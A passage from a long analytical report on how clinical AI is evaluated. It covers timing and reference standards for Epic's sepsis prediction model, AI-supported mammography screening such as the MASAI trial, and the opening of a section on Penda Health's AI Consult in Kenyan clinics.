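In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at Michigan published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model ranked the patient with sepsis higher only 63 percent of the time (an area under the curve of 0.63). The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Epic's own figures as 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight patients to find one case.

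The alarm is most useful for patients whom doctors would otherwise treat late. Healthcare Innovation, a trade magazine, reports that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, meaning before sepsis began or within three hours afterward. It also reports that 60 percent of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed received them in time. The rest of the table is calculated from these numbers.

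| Patients with sepsis | Flagged | Not flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timely antibiotics** | 660 | about 1,025 | 39% |
| **No timely antibiotics** | 183 | about 684 | 21% |

The model was about half as likely to flag the patients who most needed an alarm as it was to flag the others. Perhaps the obvious cases were easy for both doctors and the model, or perhaps the doctors' actions, which appear in the record, raised the model's scores.

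Epic objected, correctly, that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds the model already missed. Singh attributed the gap between the two sets of figures to Epic's and Michigan's different definitions of sepsis, and did not call Epic's analysis wrong. Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

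### When sepsis begins

No single test confirms sepsis. A blood culture, which checks whether microbes grow from a blood sample, takes a long time and misses many infections, according to *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis*. Researchers instead define sepsis by combining entries in the patient's record, and they use several definitions. Dutta and colleagues applied three of these definitions to the same set of scores, which the second version of Epic's model produced for 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system.

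| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main use** | Research | Hospital quality reporting | Public health surveillance |
| **Clock starts with** | Culture or antibiotics | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction |
| **Cases** | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| **Median time from arrival to onset** | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
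| **Area under the curve** | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| **Flagged patients who had sepsis** | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| **Median warning before onset** | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The choice of sepsis definition more than doubles the number of cases and more than triples the length of the warning. The model ranks patients most accurately under SEP-1, but a larger share of its alerts are right under Sepsis-3, partly because Sepsis-3 counts more people as having sepsis.

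Two studies can use the same definition of sepsis but date its onset differently. Dutta and colleagues date Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotics, whereas *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) dates it from when the patient first met all the criteria, including organ dysfunction. A warning "three hours before Sepsis-3" therefore means something different in each paper.

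Doctors' diagnoses don't settle who had sepsis either. *When Fever Hides Fire*, a review of sepsis in children, describes a study of 706 children who had sepsis according to a clinician, the formal criteria or both. The clinician's diagnosis and the criteria disagreed for 405 of them.

Sepsis-3 is also limited as a reference standard for diagnostic error because it counts a patient as a case only if somebody ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If the staff never suspected an infection, an alert for that patient is counted as a false alarm, however ill the patient was. In Graber's terms, the standard can reveal delayed diagnoses but not missed ones. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out patients who never received treatment.

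### One alert, three reference times

In a hypothetical case, a patient's record held enough information to suspect sepsis at 04:00. A doctor ordered blood cultures at 06:00, the model raised an alert at 07:30, and the patient met the formal criteria at 09:00.

| Reference time | The 07:30 alert is | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| **09:00, formal criteria met** | 1.5 hours early | Did the alert come before the case qualified as sepsis? |
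| **06:00, cultures ordered** | 1.5 hours late | Did the alert come before the doctors suspected sepsis? |
| **04:00, sufficient data** | 3.5 hours late | Did the alert come as soon as the evidence allowed? |

Graber called a diagnosis delayed if sufficient information was available earlier, which matches the third row. By that standard the doctors were late too, by two hours. The second row measures whether the alert could have helped. At 07:30 it came too late to bring forward the doctors' first suspicion. An alert at 05:00 would have been an hour late by Graber's standard but still an hour ahead of the doctors.

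The time when a patient meets the formal criteria is the most common reference time because a computer can find it in thousands of records. The 04:00 time has to come from a clinician's judgement. One way to get it is to show clinicians the record hour by hour, without the later entries, and ask when they would act. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a similar survey, in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition. If that is typical, a model could give a warning several hours before a patient meets the formal criteria and still be late by Graber's standard.

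Seven hours is probably too long. All eight patients had sepsis, and people answering a survey about sepsis will suspect it sooner than a doctor on a busy ward. A fairer test would include patients who looked similar but had something else, and count how many of them the same clinicians would have treated unnecessarily.

### A score that follows the doctors

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) moved the reference time back from when the patient met the formal sepsis criteria to when doctors placed their first relevant order. They took any of four orders as a sign that someone suspected sepsis: antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture, or a test for lactate, which rises in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Of 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 involved sepsis, and in 84.8 percent of those, at least one of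 these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

| Scores included | Area under the curve | Cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All, up to discharge** | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| **Before the formal criteria** | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| **Before the first relevant order** | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row can't test early warning because it includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. The drop between the other two rows suggests that many of the model's apparent predictions came after doctors had begun to act. Becker's Hospital Review quotes a news release in which Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said that some of the model's data probably encodes clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. Its inputs included antibiotics, for example. This problem is called label leakage, which means that the data used to make a prediction already contains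 information about the answer.

Such a model can score well even if its only rule is to go off whenever somebody orders a blood culture. Doctors at Michigan ordered cultures for 2,727 of the patients with sepsis, in half of these cases at least 46 minutes before the patient met the criteria. This alarm would thus have flagged some 1,360 patients, or 36 percent of all cases, with at least 46 minutes' warning. Epic's model flagged 38 percent with any amount of warning. For the invented patient above, the alarm would have gone off at 06:00, three hours "early", but the doctor who had just ordered the culture would have learned nothing new from it.

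Epic's model was not as bad as that, and part of the drop has other causes. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the doctors' orders. It fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09, when they moved the reference time back, against 0.15 for Epic's model. So more than half of the loss might have occurred without any copying, because there is less to go on earlier in a stay. (The nursing scores may carry some suspicion of their own, which would make the comparison less clean.)

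The value of 0.47 is also odd, because even a useless model should score about 0.5. The likely reason is that Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the reference time. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, and the first order usually came sooner. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. A score that fluctuates at random for 86 hours will usually reach a higher peak than one that fluctuates for four. This method biases the result against the model, although it can't account for all of the poor result.

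An order also doesn't always mean that a doctor suspects sepsis. Lactate was the first of the four orders in 47.1 percent of the cases, and doctors order it for other reasons too. Doctors who do suspect sepsis may wait for results before giving antibiotics, so an alert that arrives in the meantime could still speed up treatment. The first order is a strict reference time, suited to testing whether the model detected something that nobody else had noticed.

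### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still had the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 visits in four US health systems, including Michigan. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the formal criteria, and only slightly lower, between 0.80 and 0.90, for predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. When they set each site's threshold to catch 60 percent of the cases, the median warning ahead of the doctors ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta to 7.1 hours at Michigan. The second version therefore seems to detect sepsis that no one has yet acted on,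 which the first hardly did.

Those warning times leave out the patients the model didn't flag, so a model can have a long median warning time while giving many patients no warning. The 60 percent figure also overstates the share of sepsis cases the model flagged. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and dropped patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. At Michigan, the dropped patients made up 30.1 percent of all sepsis cases. The model flagged 60 percent of the remaining 69.9 percent, or about 42 percent of the total.

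The alerts can also change the reference standard. The second version was live at all four sites, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. Suppose the invented patient's doctor suspected nothing until the 07:30 alert, then ordered both at 07:40. If the patient's organs were already failing, the formal onset would be 07:40, and the alert would count as correct and ten minutes early. If the doctor had dismissed the alert and never treated an infection, the same alert would have counted as false. Wong and colleagues reply that sepsis was no more common than before the new version arrived, and that the sites had used the old version's alerts until then. This is some evidence that the alerts didn't add cases, but they could still have made the recorded onset earlier.

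Hospitals can avoid this problem by running the model without showing anyone the scores. Dutta and colleagues did so and report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, but their results were mixed. Under Sepsis-3, the area under the curve held up when they cut the scores off at the first culture or antibiotic order, but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 with a cut-off at the first lactate order. A second measure, which depends on how common sepsis is, improved with the lactate cut-off, so that cut-off probably also changed the mix of patients.

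Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, also ran the second version silently, for 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, without training it on local patients. The usual evaluation uses one score per stay, the highest from the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. This gave 0.86. But ward staff can't pick out those eight hours, because they don't know in advance when sepsis will begin. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. This gave an average of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

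Hour-by-hour scoring comes closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears. The 0.62 may still be too low for hospitals that train the model on their own patients. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with the same eight-hour limit. Part of the difference may come from the method of calculation, because Tuttle and colleagues calculated the result separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged. Most sepsis at Tufts began within 12 hours of arrival, and their method gives a model no credit for giving all new arrivals higher scores.

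### Tracing a late response

An evaluator who has chosen a reference time can divide a delay into stages if the hospital keeps records of when staff took readings, entered them and opened alerts. At a hospital using the first version of the model with a threshold of 8, the invented patient's log might look like this.

| Event | Time | Delay added | Where the delay arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nurse takes readings that suggest sepsis** | 04:00 | | |
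| **Nurse enters them in the record** | 05:00 | 1 h | Hospital |
| **Score reaches 5, Epic's lowest suggested threshold** | 06:15 | 1 h 15 min | Model |
| **Score reaches 8 and the alert goes out** | 07:30 | 1 h 15 min | Hospital's threshold |
| **Nurse opens the alert** | 08:10 | 40 min | Hospital |
| **Patient receives antibiotics** | 08:40 | 30 min | Hospital |

The alert came 3.5 hours after the readings, but only 1.25 hours of that delay was clearly due to the model. The model had no data until 05:00, so it would be unfair to measure its delay from 04:00, although that is the right starting point for judging the hospital and the model together.

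Some delays come from both the model and the hospital. The second version needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour, and how often this limitation matters depends on how quickly the hospital draws blood and runs the test. Across the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the share of sepsis cases lost for this reason ranged from 9.8 to 30.1 percent.

The hospital formally chooses the threshold, and rerunning the log with a lower one shows how much earlier the alarm would have sounded. But the model determines how many false alarms a lower threshold would add. If a threshold of 5 would have added only a few, the delay was the hospital's mistake. If it would have flagged half the ward, the hospital had no good option, and the fault lies with a model that can't separate the sick from the less sick. EHRIntelligence reports an evaluation in which higher thresholds reduced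 false alarms but missed too many cases and made late detection worse.

An alert may also never reach anyone. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan turned off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the Covid pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many. Hospitals more commonly mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the hour-by-hour result fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. They suggest that patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early, which then mutes the later, correct alert. In such a case the log would show a score above the threshold but no message, which is a failure of the hospital's settings.

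Staff may receive an alert and ignore it, which the DEER taxonomy would list as a failure under testing. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The fault may lie partly with the model as well as the hospital. If seven out of eight flagged patients don't have sepsis, as in the 2021 study, a nurse with other patients to see has some reason to leave an alert for later. A reviewer who looks only at the one patient who turned out to have sepsis will find the nurse negligent, which is the kind of hindsight McNutt and colleagues complained of. To judge the response fairly, the reviewer needs to know how often that ward's alerts were right.

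Trials suggest that the response to an alert matters at least as much as the model's score. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes a randomised trial in four children's emergency departments, which began showing staff a model's alerts at different times. The alerts were meant to help staff treat more children before they went into shock. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the share treated early was 39.0 percent with the alerts and 38.9 percent without them, and children did not get antibiotics any sooner.

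Two trials in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, had better results. In a Thai hospital, alerts raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 percent, although the median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. In the other trial, with 598 emergency patients, the hospital flagged the record and automatically notified a pharmacist, and the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Notifying the pharmacist may have caused the improvement, but the trial tested the flag and the notice together, so their effects can't be separated.

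Results from outside randomised trials need more care. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports on a rival system, TREWS, which monitored more than 590,000 patients. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. But clinicians may act fastest on patients who have a clear diagnosis and are easy to treat, and who would have done better anyway. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of another Epic score, which predicts deterioration in general. Fewer patients died when alerts went straight to the hospital's rapid response team, but this is also an association.

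Gallo and colleagues also studied the deterioration score, using a cleverer design, which the review of causal methods describes. A score above the threshold triggered a meeting between nurse and physician. Patients just above the threshold are nearly as ill as those just below it, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert and the meeting. The share who needed an escalation of care was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold. The same comparison would work for a sepsis alarm, though it would not measure the alarm's effect on patients far above the threshold, whose illness the doctors have probably noticed already.

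## Breast screening: AI flags that only later cancers can confirm

In the sepsis studies, the reference time fell within hours of the alert. In breast screening, an AI system can mark a spot where doctors find a cancer years later, and until then there may be nothing to check the mark against.

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, usually every two years. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) describes the Norwegian procedure. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either sees anything suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. These can include a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample. Of every 1,000 examinations, 33 lead to a recall and about six to a cancer diagnosis. The other 967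 women have no biopsy, and the only way to check their result is to wait. Close to two in every 1,000 women are diagnosed with breast cancer before their next screening is due, mostly because they have symptoms. Doctors call these interval cancers.

An AI system scores each mammogram for the likelihood of cancer and marks suspicious spots. A "flag" is a score above some threshold, such as one in the highest 10 percent or 1 percent. Programmes can use the score to decide how many radiologists read the mammogram, or let the AI replace one of the two readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another option, in which the AI is added as a third reader and its flags go to the consensus meeting.

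### The MASAI trial

The first randomised trial of AI in a screening programme was Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, or MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four Swedish sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read the mammograms to which the AI gave low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the interval cancers.

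| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Readings by radiologists** | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| **Women recalled** | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **Recalled, no cancer found** | 772 | 765 |
| **Interval cancers** | 82 | 93 |
| **Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity)** | 80.5% | 73.8% |

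(The interval cancer counts are calculated from the published rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.)

With AI support, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20 percent, and the result met that criterion. The ratio of the rate with AI support to the rate without it was 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are consistent with anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive only.

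### Earlier mammograms of women with cancer

The trial compares two ways of running a screening programme. Researchers have run AI on the earlier mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with cancer to find out what individual flags correspond to.

Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an earlier version of the MASAI system on the screening mammograms that preceded 429 interval cancers in southern Sweden. Two radiologists reviewed the same mammograms. They saw no sign of the cancer in 260 (61 percent), signs too subtle to count as missed in 113 (26 percent), and a cancer that the original readers had missed or misinterpreted in 56 (13 percent). The AI gave 143 of the 429 its top score, which about a tenth of all screening mammograms receive. In 83 of those 143 (19 percent of all the interval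 cancers), the AI had marked the right spot and the radiologists could also see at least subtle signs there.

One of the 83 was a 57-year-old woman with a mass that had grown since her previous mammogram. Two radiologists had read the image as normal, and 14 months later she had a 12-centimetre tumour that had spread. The AI gave another woman, aged 56, a fairly high score but did not mark the place where an aggressive cancer appeared 16 months later. The reviewers saw nothing there either.

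The reviewers looked at each screening image before the later diagnostic one, but they knew that every woman had developed cancer, which invites hindsight bias. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, tried to limit this bias by mixing 90 normal mammograms in with the interval cancers from a Swiss programme. Cancers still made up nearly three-quarters of the set, compared with less than 1 percent in real screening. Of the 119 interval cancers that an AI system could also read, the radiologists would have recalled 37 (31 percent) and saw nothing to act on in the other 82.

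The AI gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 51 percent of the cancers that the radiologists would have recalled, but to only 13.4 percent of the others. Subelack and colleagues report that it also scored 13.4 percent of women without cancer that high. At that threshold, the AI was therefore no better than chance at picking out the cancers that the radiologists couldn't see.

A Norwegian study suggests that AI can sometimes do better. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 women with cancers found at screening whose two previous mammograms had both scored in the top 10 percent on at least one of two AI models. Four years before the diagnosis, each model had marked the site of the later cancer in about six in ten of the women it had flagged. Radiologists who knew where to look classed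 89 percent of those correctly marked images as showing nothing, or nothing specific enough for a probable recall. The sample is small, however, and includes only the women whose cancers the AI had seemed best at predicting. Of the 281 women with cancer and two earlier mammograms, one model had flagged only 15 percent and the other 17 percent.

In the remaining four in ten, the model gave a high score but marked the wrong place. An evaluator who checks only whether a flagged woman later had cancer would count these flags as correct. The problem can be larger in women whose breasts are harder to read. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women with previous breast surgery or markers left from a biopsy. Of ten interval cancers that the tool had given an intermediate or high score, it marked the right spot in three.

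### Women whom the AI flagged and radiologists cleared

Studies that start from women with cancer leave out the AI flags that were not followed by a cancer. To count those flags, researchers have to start from everyone who was screened.

In *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*, Gjesvik, Moshina and colleagues (2024) followed 116,495 Norwegian women through three rounds of screening. They excluded women diagnosed before the third round, so the second-round AI scores are for women the programme had cleared. Hall's *Mammography Study Shows Elevated Future Breast Cancer Risk* (2025) summarises a Korean study by Kim and colleagues, which followed 82,899 women for a median of 5.3 years. A British study applied Mirai, a model designed to predict future cancers, to 134,217 mammograms that radiologists had read as negative. The Radiological Society of North America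 (RSNA) reports that 524 of the women screened had interval cancers, and AuntMinnieEurope's *Mirai shows promise for detecting interval breast cancers* gives the follow-up as 40 months.

| | Women flagged | When the cancers were found | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Norway** (Gjesvik and colleagues) | Top 1% of scores | About 2 to 4 years after the flag | 15% (139 of 929) |
| **Korea** (Hall) | AI positive, radiologist negative, dense breasts | Within 5 years | About 2% |
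| **Britain** (RSNA) | Top 1% of scores | Within 40 months, between screenings | 1.4% (19 of about 1,340) |

Much of the variation comes from which cancers the studies count. The Norwegian figure includes cancers found at the next screening, which the British one leaves out. The Norwegian figure may still be too low, because it omits interval cancers from the first two years after the flag. In all three studies, most of the flagged women were not diagnosed with cancer during follow-up.

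In the Korean study, women whom the AI had flagged but the radiologist had cleared were 2.3 times as likely to develop cancer as women whom both had cleared. This doesn't prove that the AI had detected tumours, because some breasts look suspicious and are also more likely to develop a new cancer. *Choice of Assessment and Subsequent Risk of Breast Cancer* reports that women recalled after ordinary screening and found not to have cancer also have about twice the usual risk of developing it later, and that missed cancers explain only part of the increase.

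### One flag, scored three ways

Suppose a 60-year-old woman has a mammogram, and the AI gives it the top score and marks a spot in her left breast. Both radiologists look at the spot and see no reason to recall her. Twenty months later she finds a lump there, and a biopsy shows cancer.

| Reference standard | Result for this woman | AI flag | Decision not to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biopsy at the time** | None taken | Cannot be scored; a false positive if "not recalled" is read as "no cancer" | Cannot be scored; correct on the same reading |
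| **Cancer within 12 months** | No cancer | False positive | Correct |
| **Cancer within 24 months** | Cancer | True positive | False negative |

The image, the flag and the decision are the same in every row. As with the sepsis alarms, the verdict depends on the time the evaluator chooses, and here a short follow-up favours the radiologists. It would also misclassify many women, because 57 percent of the interval cancers in the Swedish study by Lång and colleagues, and 63 percent in the Swiss study, appeared after the first 12 months.

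A longer follow-up has the opposite fault, because it counts flags as correct even when the tumour did not yet exist at the time of the mammogram. In the Norwegian cohort, about 1.4 percent of the women developed a cancer that the study counted, so about that share of randomly placed flags would also have counted as correct. An evaluator therefore has to compare flagged women with unflagged ones, and should count a flag as correct only if the cancer appears in the place the AI marked.

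Sweden screens women under 55 every 18 months, so a younger woman would have had another mammogram before her lump appeared. If that mammogram had also been negative, her cancer would have counted against the second screening.

### Whether the radiologists made a mistake

The cancer at 20 months makes the flag a true positive under the third standard, but it doesn't show that the radiologists should have recalled the woman. In Graber's terms, her diagnosis was delayed only if sufficient information was available earlier, and that depends on what the first mammogram showed.

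If reviewers still see nothing at the spot, the radiologists' decision was neither a missed diagnosis nor a process failure. If there was an obvious mass, like the growing one in the 57-year-old, it was both. The hard cases are cancers that showed only subtle signs, which a reviewer notices after learning where the cancer was. By the Swedish reviewers' definition, these cancers do not count as missed, and I expect that a blinded panel of the kind McNutt and colleagues wanted would disagree about many of them.

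The reviewers could see signs in 67 percent of the Swedish interval cancers with the top AI score, against 26 percent of the rest. But the radiologists had to decide without knowing that there would be a cancer. Lång and colleagues put the cancer rate among all mammograms with the top score at about 44 per 1,000, so roughly 22 of every 23 top scores are false alarms at the time. Recalling every woman with a top score would mean recalling a tenth of everyone screened, whereas Swedish programmes recall about 3 percent.

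Radiologists can also have good grounds for dismissing a flag. In the first of the two Norwegian studies by Martiniussen and colleagues, radiologists reviewed 120 flagged mammograms from women who had no cancer diagnosis in the following six years. Around 70 percent of the marks were on calcifications, small deposits of calcium that are usually harmless. The radiologists judged 93 percent of the mammograms normal when they had earlier ones for comparison, but only 58 percent when they did not. A radiologist who dismissed the 60-year-old's flag without opening her available earlier images would have skipped a useful step, which would be a process failure even if the woman had never developed cancer.

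The standard for sound work may change as the systems improve. If flags became reliable enough to justify a further scan on their own, radiologists would be expected to order one even when they saw nothing at the flagged spot.

### Who gets the biopsy

If the radiologists had recalled the woman, a biopsy might have found the cancer at once, and the AI's flag would have counted as a true positive from the start. Because they did not recall her, the flag counted as a false positive for 20 months. This is an example of verification bias, the distortion that arises when only some patients, often those who tested positive, receive the confirming test. In screening, the recall decision determines which patients receive it.

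A Dutch study of 42,236 mammograms compared the screening programme's usual two radiologists with a simulated combination of one radiologist and AI. Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of cancers, and Hall's *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (2025) gives percentages from which the remaining counts can be calculated.

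| Cancers counted | Total | Recalled by two radiologists | Recalled by one radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Found at that screening** | 291 | 291 (100%) | 282 (97%) |
| **Plus interval cancers** | 393 | 295 (75%) | 311 (79%) |
| **Plus cancers found later** | 580 | 300 (52%) | 349 (60%) |

In the first row, a cancer counts only if the two radiologists' recall led to its discovery, so they score 100 percent by definition and no other method can score higher. The AI combination outscores them once the count includes cancers found without their help.

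Suzanne van Winkel, a PhD candidate and the study's first author, says in Radboudumc's *AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists* that when the AI detects a tumour that radiologists don't yet recognise, "we call this a false positive", but that the tumour often appears in a later scan. "Often" is too strong if it refers to false positives in general. The combination recalled 2,112 mammograms, of which 1,830 had no cancer found at that screening. In 67 of those 1,830, or 3.7 percent, a cancer was found during nearly four and a half years of follow-up. The rate was about 0.6 percent among the mammograms that the combination did not recall, so a later cancer was more likely after an apparent false positive, but most apparent false positives were not followed by a cancer diagnosis in that period.

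Another way around the problem is to test flagged women whatever the radiologists think. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that offered MRI, a more sensitive scan, to women with a negative mammogram and an AI score in the top 6.9 percent. Of the 559 who had the scan, 36 (6.4 percent) had cancer. The trial confirmed those 36 flags without waiting for a lump to appear. But only a third of the invited women agreed to take part, and women with lower scores had no MRI, so the result can't show how many cancers the AI missed.

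### Correct flags that do harm

A biopsy can show whether a woman has cancer, but not whether the cancer would ever have harmed her. If it would not have, the flag is a true positive and the diagnosis is correct, yet she may have surgery, radiation and years of worry without benefit. Newman-Toker's table lists such overdiagnosis among correct labels. Overdiagnosis also changes the reference standard, because a harmless cancer that would otherwise have gone unrecorded counts as a confirmed success once a flag leads to its detection.

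The extra cancers in MASAI could include some of these. AI-supported reading found 68 in situ cancers, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue, against 45 with standard reading. Many in situ cancers never become dangerous, but about half of the increase was in high-grade cancers and none was in the lowest grade. The extra invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is a reasonable guess, but overdiagnosis would also produce small tumours confined to the breast.

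Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers, so 65 more women in that group had a cancer diagnosis. Apart from chance, there are two explanations for the difference, and they have very different implications for the trial's sensitivity figures.

If none of the 65 cancers would ever have caused harm, leaving them out lowers the sensitivity of AI-supported reading from 80.5 to 76.9 percent (273 of 355), and more than half of its lead over standard reading disappears. If they were all dangerous cancers found early, the standard group probably has about 65 similar cancers that are still undiscovered. Standard reading would then have found only 262 of about 420 cancers, or 62 percent, and its published sensitivity of 73.8 percent would be too high. Later screening rounds could help to distinguish between these explanations, because the standard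 group should catch up if AI only brought diagnoses forward.

The Dutch researchers argue that their AI's additional detections do not increase overdiagnosis, because doctors eventually found those cancers anyway. This argument holds for the cancers they could count, but it does not cover any harmless tumours among the 1,763 recalled mammograms with no known cancer, because an AI recall in a retrospective study never leads to a biopsy.

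### What a comparison of interval cancers can settle

MASAI's comparison of interval cancers avoids much of this difficulty. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, apart from chance, and the researchers counted interval cancers in both, whether or not the woman had been flagged or recalled. Finding more harmless tumours would raise the number of cancers detected at screening but would hardly lower the number that cause symptoms before the next round. A clear fall in interval cancers would therefore be good evidence that AI support had caught cancers that mattered. The number fell from 93 to 82, which is too small a difference to be sure of.

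Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure. Some are found through extra scans rather than symptoms, including half of the 18 in the study of women with previous surgery or biopsy markers, so the count depends partly on how closely doctors monitor women between screening rounds. The count also excludes slower-growing cancers that are found only at the next screening.

The comparison also covers the AI's scores, its marks, the radiologists' responses and the smaller number of readings together. Nobody can tell from it which women benefited. When a flag leads to a recall and the woman has her cancer removed, nobody can observe whether it would have surfaced 20 months later, at the next screening or never. The 60-year-old would have counted as one interval cancer in whichever group she was in, whether the AI had marked the right spot, the wrong one or nothing.

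## Kenyan clinics: physicians rating care without a confirmed diagnosis

In breast screening, a biopsy or a later cancer can eventually show that a flag was right, but most people who visit a primary care clinic with a cough, a fever or stomach pain never receive a confirmed diagnosis. They get better or go elsewhere, and the clinic has only its own notes. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, faced this problem when it tested AI Consult, an assistant that checks clinicians' work during the visit. Researchers had physicians read the notes and judge the diagnoses to find out whether the assistant reduced diagnostic errors.

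### How AI Consult works

Patients at Penda usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship but is not a physician. The officer types notes into an electronic record while AI Consult runs in the background. AI Consult sends everything entered so far, along with a summary of Kenyan guidelines, to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time the officer finishes one of five parts of the record: the main complaint and vital signs, the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis, and the medication.

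The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a danger to the patient and opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer then decides whether to change anything.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe a two-year-old who had been vomiting. A blood test showed anaemia, but the officer recorded only bacterial tonsillitis. After a red alert about the anaemia, the officer added it. The final record still listed bacterial tonsillitis, which was doubtful because the rapid test for streptococcus, the usual bacterial cause, was negative.

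### Why there was nothing to check the diagnosis against

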